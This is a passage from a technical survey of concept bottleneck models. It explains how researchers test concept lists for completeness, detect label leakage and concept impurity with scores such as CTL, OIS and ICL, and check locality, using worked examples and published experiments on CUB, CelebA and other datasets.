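Their paper also mentions a version that scores how well concepts explain a dataset, without using the trained network. Applied to true annotations, this score is the true-concept ceiling corrected for chance. The correction matters when comparing tasks with different numbers of labels. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, the ceilings for CUB and HAM10K were both 0.84, but guessing gets one bird in 200 right and one skin lesion in two. If the accuracy with the complete list is the reference, the corrected scores are about 0.84 for CUB and 0.68 for HAM10K.

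### Why CUB is complete by construction

The usual version of CUB passes the test because its 112 concept values describe the species and together identify it. A lookup table with one row per species therefore gets every label right. Animals with Attributes 2, another common benchmark, has a fixed profile of 85 concepts for each of its 50 animal classes. Marcou and colleagues treat it as complete for the same reason.

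In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the original annotations, in which one crowdworker described each photograph. They trained logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees on these annotations. The neural network did best, but identified only 37.5% of the birds. The concepts are visual attributes of birds in both versions, but changing the source of their values lowered accuracy from 100% to 37.5%.

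The two sets of annotations agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the pairs where the worker was most certain, so hesitant workers explain little of the disagreement. Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreement. A species may have a feature that a particular photograph doesn't show, such as leg colour when the legs are out of sight. The majority vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. And some workers made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible.

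Missing concepts explain only part of the gap between the 37.5% and a standard classifier's 82.5%. Annotation errors also contribute, and so may the small number of photographs, about 59 per species, some of which are used for testing. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat about 37% as the middle of a plausible range and not as a strict ceiling. They describe CUB as concept-incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and Marcou and colleagues describe it as complete, but they are referring to concept values fixed by species, so the two descriptions are compatible. Researchers who claim that a model "works on a complete list" should say which annotations they used.

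### Lists written by language models

Many recent models use no human annotations. A language model writes phrases that describe each class, and a vision-language model, which places images and text in a shared space, scores how well each phrase fits an image. Such lists are usually incomplete. In one common method, the language model receives only the class names, so it describes a typical member of each class and may leave out what distinguishes similar classes in the actual images. As Espinosa Zarlenga points out, the concepts must also be easy to put into words, and the vision-language model must be able to recognise them, which is doubtful in specialised fields.

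These lists come without true concept values, so researchers often judge them by the accuracy of the finished model. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in the papers that introduce them, and infers that the lists lack information. This is plausible, but inaccurate concept scores or an overly simple head could also lower accuracy.

High accuracy is even less informative about whether the list is complete. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with a linear concept layer stayed highly accurate whatever the list contained, even when the "concepts" were not real words. This is probably because each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the image, so with enough phrases of any kind, the head can recover most of those numbers, whatever the phrases mean. The paper also proposes a metric for how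 well a list suits a set of images, based on how concentrated the concept scores are. In preliminary experiments, the metric helped to find irrelevant concepts to remove. But because it measures relevance, it can rate a list highly even if the list omits a concept the task needs.

For a direct test, researchers can have people annotate at least a sample of the images for the listed phrases, then train heads on those annotations in the usual way. Or they can run the automated method on a dataset that already has concept annotations, as Parisini and colleagues suggest for measuring leakage.

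### What to do when the list falls short

If a more flexible head closes the gap, using one is the easiest fix. The drawback is that a neural network's reasoning from concepts to label is harder to follow than the weights of a linear head, which people can read directly. Parisini and colleagues warn that keeping a linear head for readability may sacrifice some of the interpretability it was meant to provide, because of the added leakage.

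If no head closes the gap, the next step is to improve the concepts. The best head's mistakes help identify what the concepts miss. When two species have the same concept values, an ornithologist who compares them can often name the feature that tells them apart. Sometimes that feature is already on the list but in too crude a form, and replacing "long beak" with the beak's length, for example, would be enough.

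*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find candidates automatically, by searching inside a large pretrained model for a feature whose relations to two listed concepts contradict the relation between those concepts. In the paper's example, a traveller knows only the distances to the North and South Poles and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Digging into the Earth shortens both, if distance is measured along the smaller sphere at the traveller's depth, so the contradiction points to depth as a missing concept. In 50 simulations, the method's score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. The method can't show that a list is complete, because a missing concept that is unrelated to the others, like lamp *d*, creates no such contradiction.

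When better concepts are unavailable or too expensive, people can keep a strict bottleneck and accept lower accuracy. That accuracy can be far below the ceiling set by the true concept values. On the 22-concept version of CUB, the ceiling is roughly 84%, but Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model reached 47.6%. Most of that shortfall comes from the encoder's mistakes. The other outputs can often compensate for a wrong one when there are 112 concepts, but less so when there are only 22.

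The last option is to add a residual channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's model reached 73.3% on the same task with one, and some training methods keep corrections effective despite the channel. Parisini and colleagues warn, however, that a model may rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts. They also conclude that if a task has an incomplete concept list and no further annotations, it is unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete lists are normal in practice, so this standard would rule out most real uses.

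Extra capacity doesn't guarantee that a model will recover missing concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, one concept list for robot images omitted foot shape, which the label depended on. Three architectures could pass extra information to the head, but even with perfect corrections to the listed concepts, none outperformed an ordinary network. The concept embedding model had encoded foot shape, but in a different form for robot types absent from its training data, so a model fitted to the familiar types could not decode it. Verghese and colleagues found that incomplete lists also make a correct intervention more likely to worsen the prediction, so anyone who adds a residual channel should test interventions as well as accuracy.

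## Testing whether concept outputs carry extra label information

The quickest test for label leakage is whether a trained model beats the true-concept ceiling, which it can do only if its concept outputs carry extra information about the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the margin as its leakage score, called surplus accuracy here:

surplus accuracy = max(label accuracy − true-concept ceiling, 0)

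The paper measured it on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. One version of the task has eight concepts, such as "clothes" and "tops", which sort the ten classes into only six groups. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, are all tops. A head given only the correct group can do no better than always predict the same class for that group, so it gets at most six of the ten classes right, an accuracy ceiling of 60%. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, 31 points above that ceiling.

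A second version adds three concepts about seasons, which raise the ceiling to 100%. The same kind of model reached 92.0%. Its surplus was zero because no model can exceed 100%, so a surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage.

Even a linear head can use leaked information. In the lamp example with the list {*a*, *b*}, the output for *a* was 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on lamps *a* and *d*. Suppose the head predicts "yes" whenever the output for *a* plus 0.8 times the output for *b* is above 0.9. This rule gives the right label for all eight combinations of the three lamps, so the model reaches 100% accuracy, above the 75% ceiling.

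The researchers also tested a remedy on FashionMNIST by connecting each class only to its relevant concepts. The surplus fell from about 30 points to zero, and label accuracy fell to about 57%. They conclude that this design avoids leakage. The result shows that the restricted head no longer gained from extra information, but the concept outputs could still have carried some that the head could not use.

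### Testing part of the list at a time

Surplus accuracy fails on complete lists because the true concepts leave nothing to add. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gets around this by starting with the concepts that matter least:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first concept, and another to predict it from the model's output for that concept.
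3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of real "yes" cases found, and 1 is perfect.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, then the first three, and so on through the list.
5. Average the differences, counting negative ones as zero, and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

The early steps are the most informative. Lamp *e* is unrelated to the majority label, so a classifier that sees only the output for *e* should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the output carries label information that the concept itself does not, even if the full list of concepts is complete.

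The paper applies this test to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A standard model trained on human annotations scored 0.41, while a model trained on a vision-language model's answers about each photograph scored 0.99.

Low scores are harder to interpret. On CUB, a model with automatically labeled concepts scored only 0.01, although it predicted species about as well as the standard model (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69). Its outputs matched the named concepts poorly, so some of its accuracy probably came from other information in the images. But CUB's true concept values predict species so well that the model's outputs had little chance of predicting them better at any step.

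### The concepts-task leakage score

The CTL score of Parisini and colleagues avoids training classifiers and examines each output separately. For concept *i* it is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

The numerator is the label leakage in bits, as defined earlier. Dividing it by the label's entropy gives the leakage as a fraction of the total information in the label. The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts.

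In the lamp model with the list {*a*, *b*}, the leaky output for *a* has a label leakage of 0.311 bits. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, so the CTL for *a* is also 0.311. The output for *b* equals its true value and has a CTL of 0, so the model's average CTL is about 0.156.

Dividing by H(Y) makes scores comparable as proportions of the label's entropy, but not as amounts of information. The same 0.311 bits would give a score of only 0.04 on CUB, where the species label has an entropy of 7.6 bits.

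The score replaces negative differences with zero because, as Parisini and colleagues explain, an output that carries less information about the label than its concept does is a sign of poor concept learning, not leakage. This also stops one badly learned concept from cancelling out the leakage in another. However, it biases the score slightly upward, because when a clean output's estimated difference varies slightly around zero, the score keeps only the positive errors.

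Parisini and colleagues estimate the information in a soft output by looking at each example's three nearest neighbours. The estimate is high if photographs with similar outputs for "black wings" mostly show the same species, and close to zero if their species are as mixed as in the whole dataset. As a check, they applied their score to hard models on several datasets, and the results did not differ significantly from zero.

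CTL can detect differences between models that accuracy does not show. On 3dshapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models with λ values of 0.1 and 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly, but CTL was clearly higher for the model with the lower λ. Across their datasets, CTL also correlated with how much accuracy models lost when all their concept outputs were replaced with true values.

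A positive score is strong evidence that the output carries extra label information, because an output that depended only on the true concept and random noise could not contain more information about the label than the concept does. Uncertainty about wing colour alone therefore doesn't raise the score. Any additional label information must have come from elsewhere in the input.

This argument assumes the annotations are correct. Suppose annotators record lamp *a* wrongly one time in ten, while the encoder always gets it right. The annotations carry 0.119 bits of information about the label and the encoder's output carries 0.189, so the CTL for *a* is 0.070 even though nothing has leaked. On datasets with noisy annotations, a small positive score may only mean that the encoder is more accurate than the annotators.

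### How leakage arises without training on labels

Leakage can occur without joint training, in which errors on the label change the encoder. The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues used scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images that showed neither digit. They trained the encoder without the label, then fixed it and trained the head separately. The head's accuracy of 69% on a balanced task means that the two scores together carried at least 0.11 bits about the label, all of it leakage.

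To find out what the outputs contained, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the direction in which the digit images vary most. An image's position along that direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The correlation with this position was −0.72 for the "is a 4" output and −0.67 for the "is a 5" output. The encoder had therefore put rough information about the image into the outputs for two irrelevant concepts.

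Their explanation that a score reflects an image's distance from the concept's boundary needs care here. An encoder that has seen no fours cannot have learned where the boundary around fours lies. Training only pushed its scores towards "no". The scores still varied slightly, following the main differences between the images.

The same thing can happen with useful concepts. Suppose light from lamp *d* makes lamp *a* look brighter. An encoder trained only to recognise *a* would score *a* slightly higher whenever *d* is on. Its scores could be exactly those in the earlier example (0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95), although nobody trained it on the label.

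In another of their experiments, the data had two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. A head trained on the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, one trained on the encoder's outputs reached 95.9%, and a network trained directly on the two features reached 99.3%. The encoder had barely changed the data, so its outputs kept most of the information a classifier needed.

### Random concepts and hard outputs

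Mahinpei and colleagues ran their experiment with different numbers of random, meaningless concepts. The table shows the head's accuracy in distinguishing the even digits (0 and 6) from the odd ones (1 and 7), averaged over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Head given the true yes/no values | Head given soft outputs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
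| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

The surplus accuracy, shown in the last column, grows with the number of concepts. Each soft output adds another partial description of the image, and with 100 of them the head comes close to the 99% accuracy that a similar network reaches from the pixels.

The middle column stops improving at about 78%, probably because of how the researchers drew the boundaries. Each concept gives every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, adds up the weighted pixels and compares the total with a threshold. Since all the weights are positive, the total mostly reflects how much ink the digit contains. Most of the concepts therefore test whether the digit has less ink than some amount, so adding another 50 helps little. Zeros and sixes tend to have more ink than ones and sevens, which would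 explain why these supposedly meaningless concepts can help predict whether a digit is odd or even.

Later papers differ on whether hard outputs leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. The table can't settle the question because its "hard" values are the true answers, not an encoder's rounded outputs.

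The definition of label leakage implies that a hard output can leak only through its mistakes, but a few mistakes are enough. Suppose a hard output for lamp *a* is right 95% of the time, and every mistake makes it agree with the label. The output matches the label 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the true lamp, and leaks 0.089 bits. Joint or sequential training could use such mistakes.

### Concept weight and output type

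Once a test has found label leakage, the easiest remedy is to raise λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training. Parisini and colleagues trained models at low, middle and high λ and found that leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. At very high values, leakage in the soft models rose again on 3dshapes. On the tabular majority task, only three of five training runs reached a label accuracy above 90% at each of the very high settings, 10, 20 and 50. They therefore recommend using the scores to find a middle range of λ for each kind of model.

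Changing the output type also helps test for leakage. At low λ, models that pass on logits leaked about as much as models that pass on probabilities. As λ rose, leakage fell less in the logit models and levelled off at a higher value.

However, converting a finished model's logits into probabilities would not remove the leakage, because each logit corresponds to exactly one probability and both carry the same information. The benefit must come from training the model with probabilities. A related experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues suggests that probabilities can also make leaked information harder to use. In their task with three exclusive concepts, changing the encoder's unbounded outputs to values between 0 and 1 cut the head's accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, which was still 15 percentage points above what the true concepts allowed.

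### Label information split between outputs

CTL examines one output at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when outputs are combined. With the lamp list {*a*, *b*} again, suppose each picture has a speck of dust on the left or the right, at random. The encoder slightly raises the output for *a* if the speck is on the left. It slightly raises the output for *b* if the speck is on the left and the label is "no", or on the right and the label is "yes".

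Neither change alone carries information about the label, because the side of the speck is random. Each output still gives 0.189 bits about the label, the same as its true concept, so both CTL scores are zero. But a head that receives both outputs can predict the label perfectly, because the label is "yes" whenever exactly one of them has been raised.

Nothing in ordinary training favors hiding the label this thoroughly, but label information can easily spread over several outputs. The joint measure of Makonnen and colleagues, I(Y; Ĉ | C), is designed for such cases. Here it equals 0.5 bits, which is all the information about the label that *a* and *b* don't provide. Surplus accuracy also detects the extra information, since the model reaches 100% accuracy against a ceiling of 75%.

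To estimate the joint measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the concept outputs. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's cross-entropy is. They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the outputs. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. However, the estimates depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, although true leakage cannot be. Decision trees trained with XGBoost gave the most reliable results.

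Adding lamp *d* to the list reduces both the joint measure and surplus accuracy to zero, although the outputs for *a* and *b* haven't changed. Researchers can still find the hidden label by testing these two outputs as a group. Together they give 1 bit about the label, while the true values of *a* and *b* give only 0.5 bits. This test needs flexible classifiers, because the label depends on whether the two small changes match, which a linear classifier cannot detect. The test that starts with the least relevant concepts uses linear classifiers, so it cannot detect this either.

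### Label information that bypasses the scores

CTL can also be near zero because label information reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* computed CTL for four kinds of model on a robot classification task with an incomplete concept list. An energy-based model scored lowest. It detects concepts from an encoding of the image and, until someone corrects a concept, predicts the label from that same encoding rather than from the concepts. Its concept scores can therefore be free of extra label information while its prediction hardly depends on them.

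The paper also includes a test of whether a model relies on more than its yes/no concept predictions. The researchers rounded selected concept outputs to "present" or "absent". Rounding adds no new knowledge about the concepts, so any change in accuracy must come from changing the other information that reaches the head.

| Model | CTL | Change in accuracy after using the model's own answers (points) |
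|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | −6.0 |

The CTL scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. Comparing the first and last rows is more useful. The standard model's outputs carried some extra label information, but its head had learned from true concept values and lost nothing when rounded answers replaced those outputs. The energy-based model had almost no measured leakage but still lost 6 points, because the replacement forced it to predict from concepts instead of from the image.

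Accuracy can drop in this test even without leakage. Rounding 0.6 to 1 removes information about the encoder's uncertainty, and that loss alone can lower accuracy. A drop shows that the model depends on something besides its yes/no concept predictions, and CTL helps show whether that includes extra label information.

Concept embedding models cause a similar problem because they compute a probability for each concept, but the head receives a vector. Parisini and colleagues found that CTL for the probabilities fell as λ rose, much as in ordinary bottleneck models, while the vectors still carried a lot of label information. Scoring only the probabilities would miss that information. CTL can't be applied directly to the vectors, since estimates for vectors and for single concept values have different biases.

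They instead measured how much information the vectors carry about the label, without subtracting what the true concepts carry. Models with higher values had higher label accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relationship. This measure can rank similar models, but it can't separate extra information from the information that the concepts should supply.

A correction selects the vector that matches the true concept, such as the "present" vector for "black wings" when a bird has black wings. In some of these models, that vector carried more information about the label than the other one did. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and the tabular task, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K.

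### One bad concept in a long list

Averaging can hide a serious leak. If one output out of 112 has a CTL of 0.311 and the rest have none, the average is 0.003, which is easy to dismiss as noise even though that one output might determine many of the model's predictions.

The CelebA results show the opposite problem, where two models have nearly the same average for different reasons. The standard model scored 0.41 on the test that starts with the least relevant concepts, and LaBo, which takes its concept scores from a vision-language model, scored 0.42. A few concepts, notably "big lips" and "bald", accounted for most of the leakage in the standard model, while every concept in LaBo leaked a little. Removing or retraining a few concepts could therefore improve the standard model but would do little for LaBo.

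Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage varied between concepts in a single model. They suggest using each concept's score to judge how risky it is to correct that concept. Reporting the highest CTL alongside the average would reveal a single leaky concept, but when there are many concepts, the highest score is also the most likely to be inflated by chance. Repeating the estimate on fresh data would show whether the same concept scores highest again.

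## Testing whether one concept's output carries other concepts

Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*). The true value of "grey wings" therefore predicts grey tails better than chance, so a model's output for "grey wings" is impure only if it predicts grey tails better than the true value does.

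### Building the purity matrix

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make the right comparison with a table they call the purity matrix:

1. Run the model on its test data and split the results into 80% for training and 20% for scoring.
2. For each output *i* and each concept *j*, train a small neural network to predict the true value of *j* from output *i* alone.
3. Write that network's AUC on the scoring data in row *i*, column *j*.
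4. Build a second matrix in the same way from the true concept values, and subtract it from the first.

The small networks can recover concepts that ranking by the raw score misses, such as lamp *d* from the four-valued output for lamp *a*.

Suppose someone rewires the three lamps so that *a* and *b* match in 80% of pictures, while *d* stays independent. Each lamp is still on half the time. The true *a* now predicts *b* with an AUC of 0.8. In the model, the output for *a* also carries *d*, the output for *b* is a hard output that is wrong at random one time in ten, and the output for *d* is perfect. Each cell shows the AUC from the output minus the AUC from the true concept.

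| Output for | Predicting *a* | Predicting *b* | Predicting *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 1.00 − 0.50 = +0.50 |
| *b* | 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06 | 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| *d* | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

The only impurity is the +0.50 in the top row. The output for *a* predicts *b* well, but no better than it should. The negative entries come from mistakes in the output for *b*, which make that output worse at predicting both *b* and the related lamp *a*.

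### The oracle impurity score

The oracle impurity score (OIS) reduces the matrix of differences to one number, where *k* is the number of concepts:

OIS = (2/*k*) × √(sum of the squared differences)

No difference can exceed 0.5, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The lamp model scores 2/3 × √(0.50² + 0.10² + 0.06²), which is about 0.34.

Squaring removes the minus signs, so the score counts missing information as well as extra. If the output for *a* were clean, the lamp model would have no impurity but would still score 0.08. Keeping only the positive off-diagonal differences avoids this.

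The score also shrinks as the number of concepts grows. A single difference of 0.50 gives a score of 0.33 with three concepts but only 0.009 with CUB's 112. With many concepts, the largest entries in the matrix are more informative than the score, but CUB's matrix has 12,544 entries and each requires its own network.

### Information spread over several outputs

Two outputs together can predict a concept even if neither predicts it alone. The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same 2023 paper, is meant to detect this. For each concept, it excludes the concept's "niche", the outputs whose absolute correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold. A network then predicts the concept from the remaining outputs, and the score is its AUC, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the remaining outputs carry no information about the concept.

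Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract the result for the true concepts. In the rewired example, lamps *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose all three outputs are perfect. At thresholds below 0.6, the niche for *a* contains the outputs for *a* and *b*, and the output for *d* predicts *a* with an AUC of 0.5. At higher thresholds, the output for *b* leaves the niche and predicts *a* with an AUC of 0.8. The average over thresholds for *a* is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Lamp *b* gets the same value and lamp *d* gets 0.5, so a perfect model scores 0.58.

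### Comparing outputs with outputs

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of Parisini and colleagues measures how much information two outputs share, and subtracts what the two true concepts share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)))

The model's score is the average over all pairs. In the earlier example with four independent lamps, the output for *a* also showed whether lamp *e* was on. That output has an entropy of 2 bits and shares 1 bit with the output for *e*, so the ICL for the pair is 1/√2, or 0.71. The other five pairs score zero, so the average is 0.12.

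ICL needs no helper networks, and mistakes that only weaken the link between two outputs don't raise it. But because ICL compares outputs only with each other, it can miss an output that carries another concept. If an encoder swapped the outputs for two independent lamps, each output would carry the other's concept completely, but their ICL would be zero because the two outputs would still share no information. A check of concept accuracy would find the swap.

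ICL can also be too high because it counts any information that two outputs share, such as the blurriness of a photograph or the presence of an object that isn't in the concept list, like a lamp. Estimating I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) directly avoids both errors because it compares each output with the true value of the other concept.

### The dispute over the scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their scores on handmade outputs for 3,000 examples of five mildly correlated yes/no concepts. In the clean version, each output was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow slices, and the choice of slice encoded the other four concepts. From the clean version to the impure one, the OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the NIS from 66% to 72%. Four metrics from disentanglement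 learning changed by at most half a percentage point.

The test shows that the OIS can detect impurity that those metrics miss, but it doesn't show that the OIS measures the amount of impurity well. In the impure version, each output determines all five concepts. If the hidden coordinates behind the concepts had a variance of 1, a true concept would predict another with an AUC of about 0.58, and perfect helper networks would give an OIS of about 75%. The helper networks apparently missed most of the information, perhaps because the slices were only 0.003 wide. The clean version also scored above zero.

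They also trained a model on dSprites images with an added background colour that matched the label 75% of the time. On images without the added colours, the model still predicted the concepts well but predicted the labels badly. Both of its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained on the original images. Because the colour was a clue to the label, the original fault may have been label leakage, which also appears as impurity when the label depends on the concepts.

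Parisini and colleagues found that hard models had an OIS above zero on every dataset they tried, with values similar to those of soft and logit models with considerable leakage. The ICL of hard models was not significantly different from zero. When they recomputed the OIS for the same model, it varied so much that they usually couldn't use it to distinguish models with different amounts of leakage.

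The way the score is calculated explains both problems. The OIS includes the mistakes that hard encoders make. Noise also raises the score, because squared errors can't cancel. The tabular majority task has 1,000 test examples, which leaves only 200 for scoring each helper network. With 200 examples, an estimated AUC is typically off by about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5. Errors of that size in every off-diagonal difference would give a clean three-concept model an OIS of about 0.065.

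The NIS did worse. It was high for hard models on all datasets, and when two models had nearly equal accuracy, it tended to be lower for the one that leaked more and lost more accuracy under intervention. This is possibly because a very impure output correlates with several concepts, so it falls in their niches and the test excludes it.

Parisini and colleagues also compared the scores with the accuracy that models lost when true values replaced all their concept outputs. On CUB, the correlation was 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for the OIS, and on the skin lesion images it was 0.41 and −0.06. CTL, their label leakage score, outperformed the OIS on all eight datasets, but the OIS did slightly better than ICL on three of them, even though the paper concludes that its scores outperform the OIS on all eight. The comparison is also indirect, because an output can carry information about another concept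 that the head does not use, so a good measure of impurity need not predict lost label accuracy.

Researchers still use the older scores. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report an OIS of 3.8% on CUB for hard models with independent training, rising to 12.3% after they removed a random half of the concepts. The rise is hard to attribute to impurity, since the encoder never learned from the species labels and could pass on only zeros and ones. Their scores for the soft joint model on CUB, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, may be a copying error, because they are identical to those published in 2023 for the handmade clean outputs.

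### Why uncorrelated outputs can still be impure

One way to try to keep concepts apart is to make their outputs uncorrelated. Concept whitening (2020) does this inside an image network by removing the correlations between the network's internal dimensions, then rotating them so that each named concept lines up with one dimension.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but left "is a 3" unaligned. They chose a training run that passed the method's own purity checks, including an AUC above 0.9 for both aligned concepts. They then trained a small network to predict each concept from a single dimension, and it was over 95% accurate for every combination of concept and dimension. Always answering "no" would be only about 83%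 accurate, so the dimensions carried a lot of information about the wrong concepts.

A concept's output can be uncorrelated with another concept and still depend on it. Suppose the output for lamp *a* is positive when *a* is on and negative when *a* is off, and its size is 1 when lamp *e* is on and 0.5 when *e* is off. The output has no correlation with *e*, but its size shows whether *e* is on.

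The other reason is that each dimension in this network is a small grid of numbers, which the purity checks reduce to a single number. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that later layers can use the whole grid. But in their own network, the final layer received only each dimension's average, so the test shows what the grids contained and may overstate what reached the prediction.

### Embedding models

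Similarly, concept embedding models produce probabilities that are easy to score, but the head takes vectors as input. Parisini and colleagues trained these models with different values of λ and different rates of random correction. As either increased, ICL for the probabilities fell, much as in ordinary bottleneck models, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts.

The information each vector carries about other concepts was measured as I(vector *i*; Cⱼ) / H(Cⱼ), averaged over pairs of concepts. As this increased, the vectors also became better at predicting their own concepts, and no setting improved these predictions while reducing the information about other concepts. The measure doesn't subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so some of the increase is legitimate if the concepts are correlated. This isn't a problem for the versions of dSprites and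 3dshapes with independent concepts, where a vector should carry no information about any other concept.

A low ICL for the probabilities is therefore not evidence that an embedding model is pure. The purity matrix is easier to apply to such a model because its helper networks can take a whole vector as input.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

An encoder can also predict a concept from the wrong pixels. *Locality* means that a concept's output depends only on the part of the image that determines the concept, such as the tail for "white tail". This is a separate property from purity, as two lamp examples show:

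- If lamps *a* and *b* always match in the data, an encoder can predict *a* by looking at *b*. The output equals the true *a*, so there is no impurity, but it will be wrong as soon as the lamps differ.
- If light from lamp *d* makes lamp *a* look brighter, an encoder that looks only at *a* can still have an output that carries *d*. It respects locality but is impure.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for this problem on CUB with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The output for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the output for leg colour did not depend on the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training, so training on the label can't be the only cause. They warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

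*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* changes the images instead. On CUB, blacking out the body part that a concept describes changed the concept's output by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered.

CUB's annotations encourage this because they describe the species, including parts that are not visible in the image. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found a similar effect in chest x-rays. When every image in a class had the same concept values, the saliency maps for all concepts looked similar. With separate annotations for each image, the model used different features for different concepts, although some were still outside the correct region.

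The locality paper also shows that purity scores can miss the problem. The researchers made images containing two shapes, each independently a triangle or a square, and trained encoders with three to seven layers, all of which predicted every concept correctly. They then searched for changes outside a shape's own region that would alter its output as much as possible. These changes shifted the outputs by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer encoders. Yet the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth. Purity scores are computed on ordinary images, where these outputs were correct and revealed little about the other shape. The altered images may not resemble any the model would receive in use, so the size of these shifts is a poor guide to everyday errors.

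### What to do about a positive result

After finding an excess, researchers should repeat the measurement on a new split of the data. They should then check whether label leakage explains the excess by comparing how well the output and the true concept predict the other concept among examples with the same label. In the lamp model whose output for *a* carried *a* and the label, the output predicts *b* no better than the true *a* does within each label, so the apparent impurity disappears. If the output carries *a* and *d*, the excess about *d* remains. This check could show whether label leakage caused the impurity in Mahinpei and colleagues' model M1. It can't work on the usual version of CUB, because every bird of a species has the same concept values.

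If label leakage explains the excess, its remedies apply. Otherwise the encoder needs attention. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generally found more impurity with logits than with probabilities. On the tabular majority task, small encoders were less accurate and more impure than large ones, and encoder size mattered more than head size. Making an image encoder deeper may increase its dependence on irrelevant pixels, though, as the locality experiment found.

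Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training the outputs to share as little information as possible if the concepts are independent. For related concepts, such as grey wings and grey tails, this would penalise correct predictions. Parisini and colleagues instead recommend encoders that learn how the concepts are related, for example by predicting them one after another and using each prediction to make the next. These encoders still need to be tested for label leakage.

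Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on how much information the concept outputs carry about the photograph. On CUB, the penalty lowered the OIS from 4.3% to 2.4% in a probabilistic model, but only from 3.8% to 3.6% in the independently trained hard model. Concept accuracy also rose slightly in the probabilistic model. Because the OIS includes missing information, better concept predictions may explain part of the drop in OIS there.

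Sometimes the training data is the cause. If every grey-winged bird in it has a grey tail, the encoder can't learn from the annotations to distinguish the two concepts. The locality paper recommends collecting examples with more varied combinations of concepts. In its experiments, models trained on more combinations changed their output for a concept less when the other concepts changed.

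## Which failure damages accuracy, correction and interpretation

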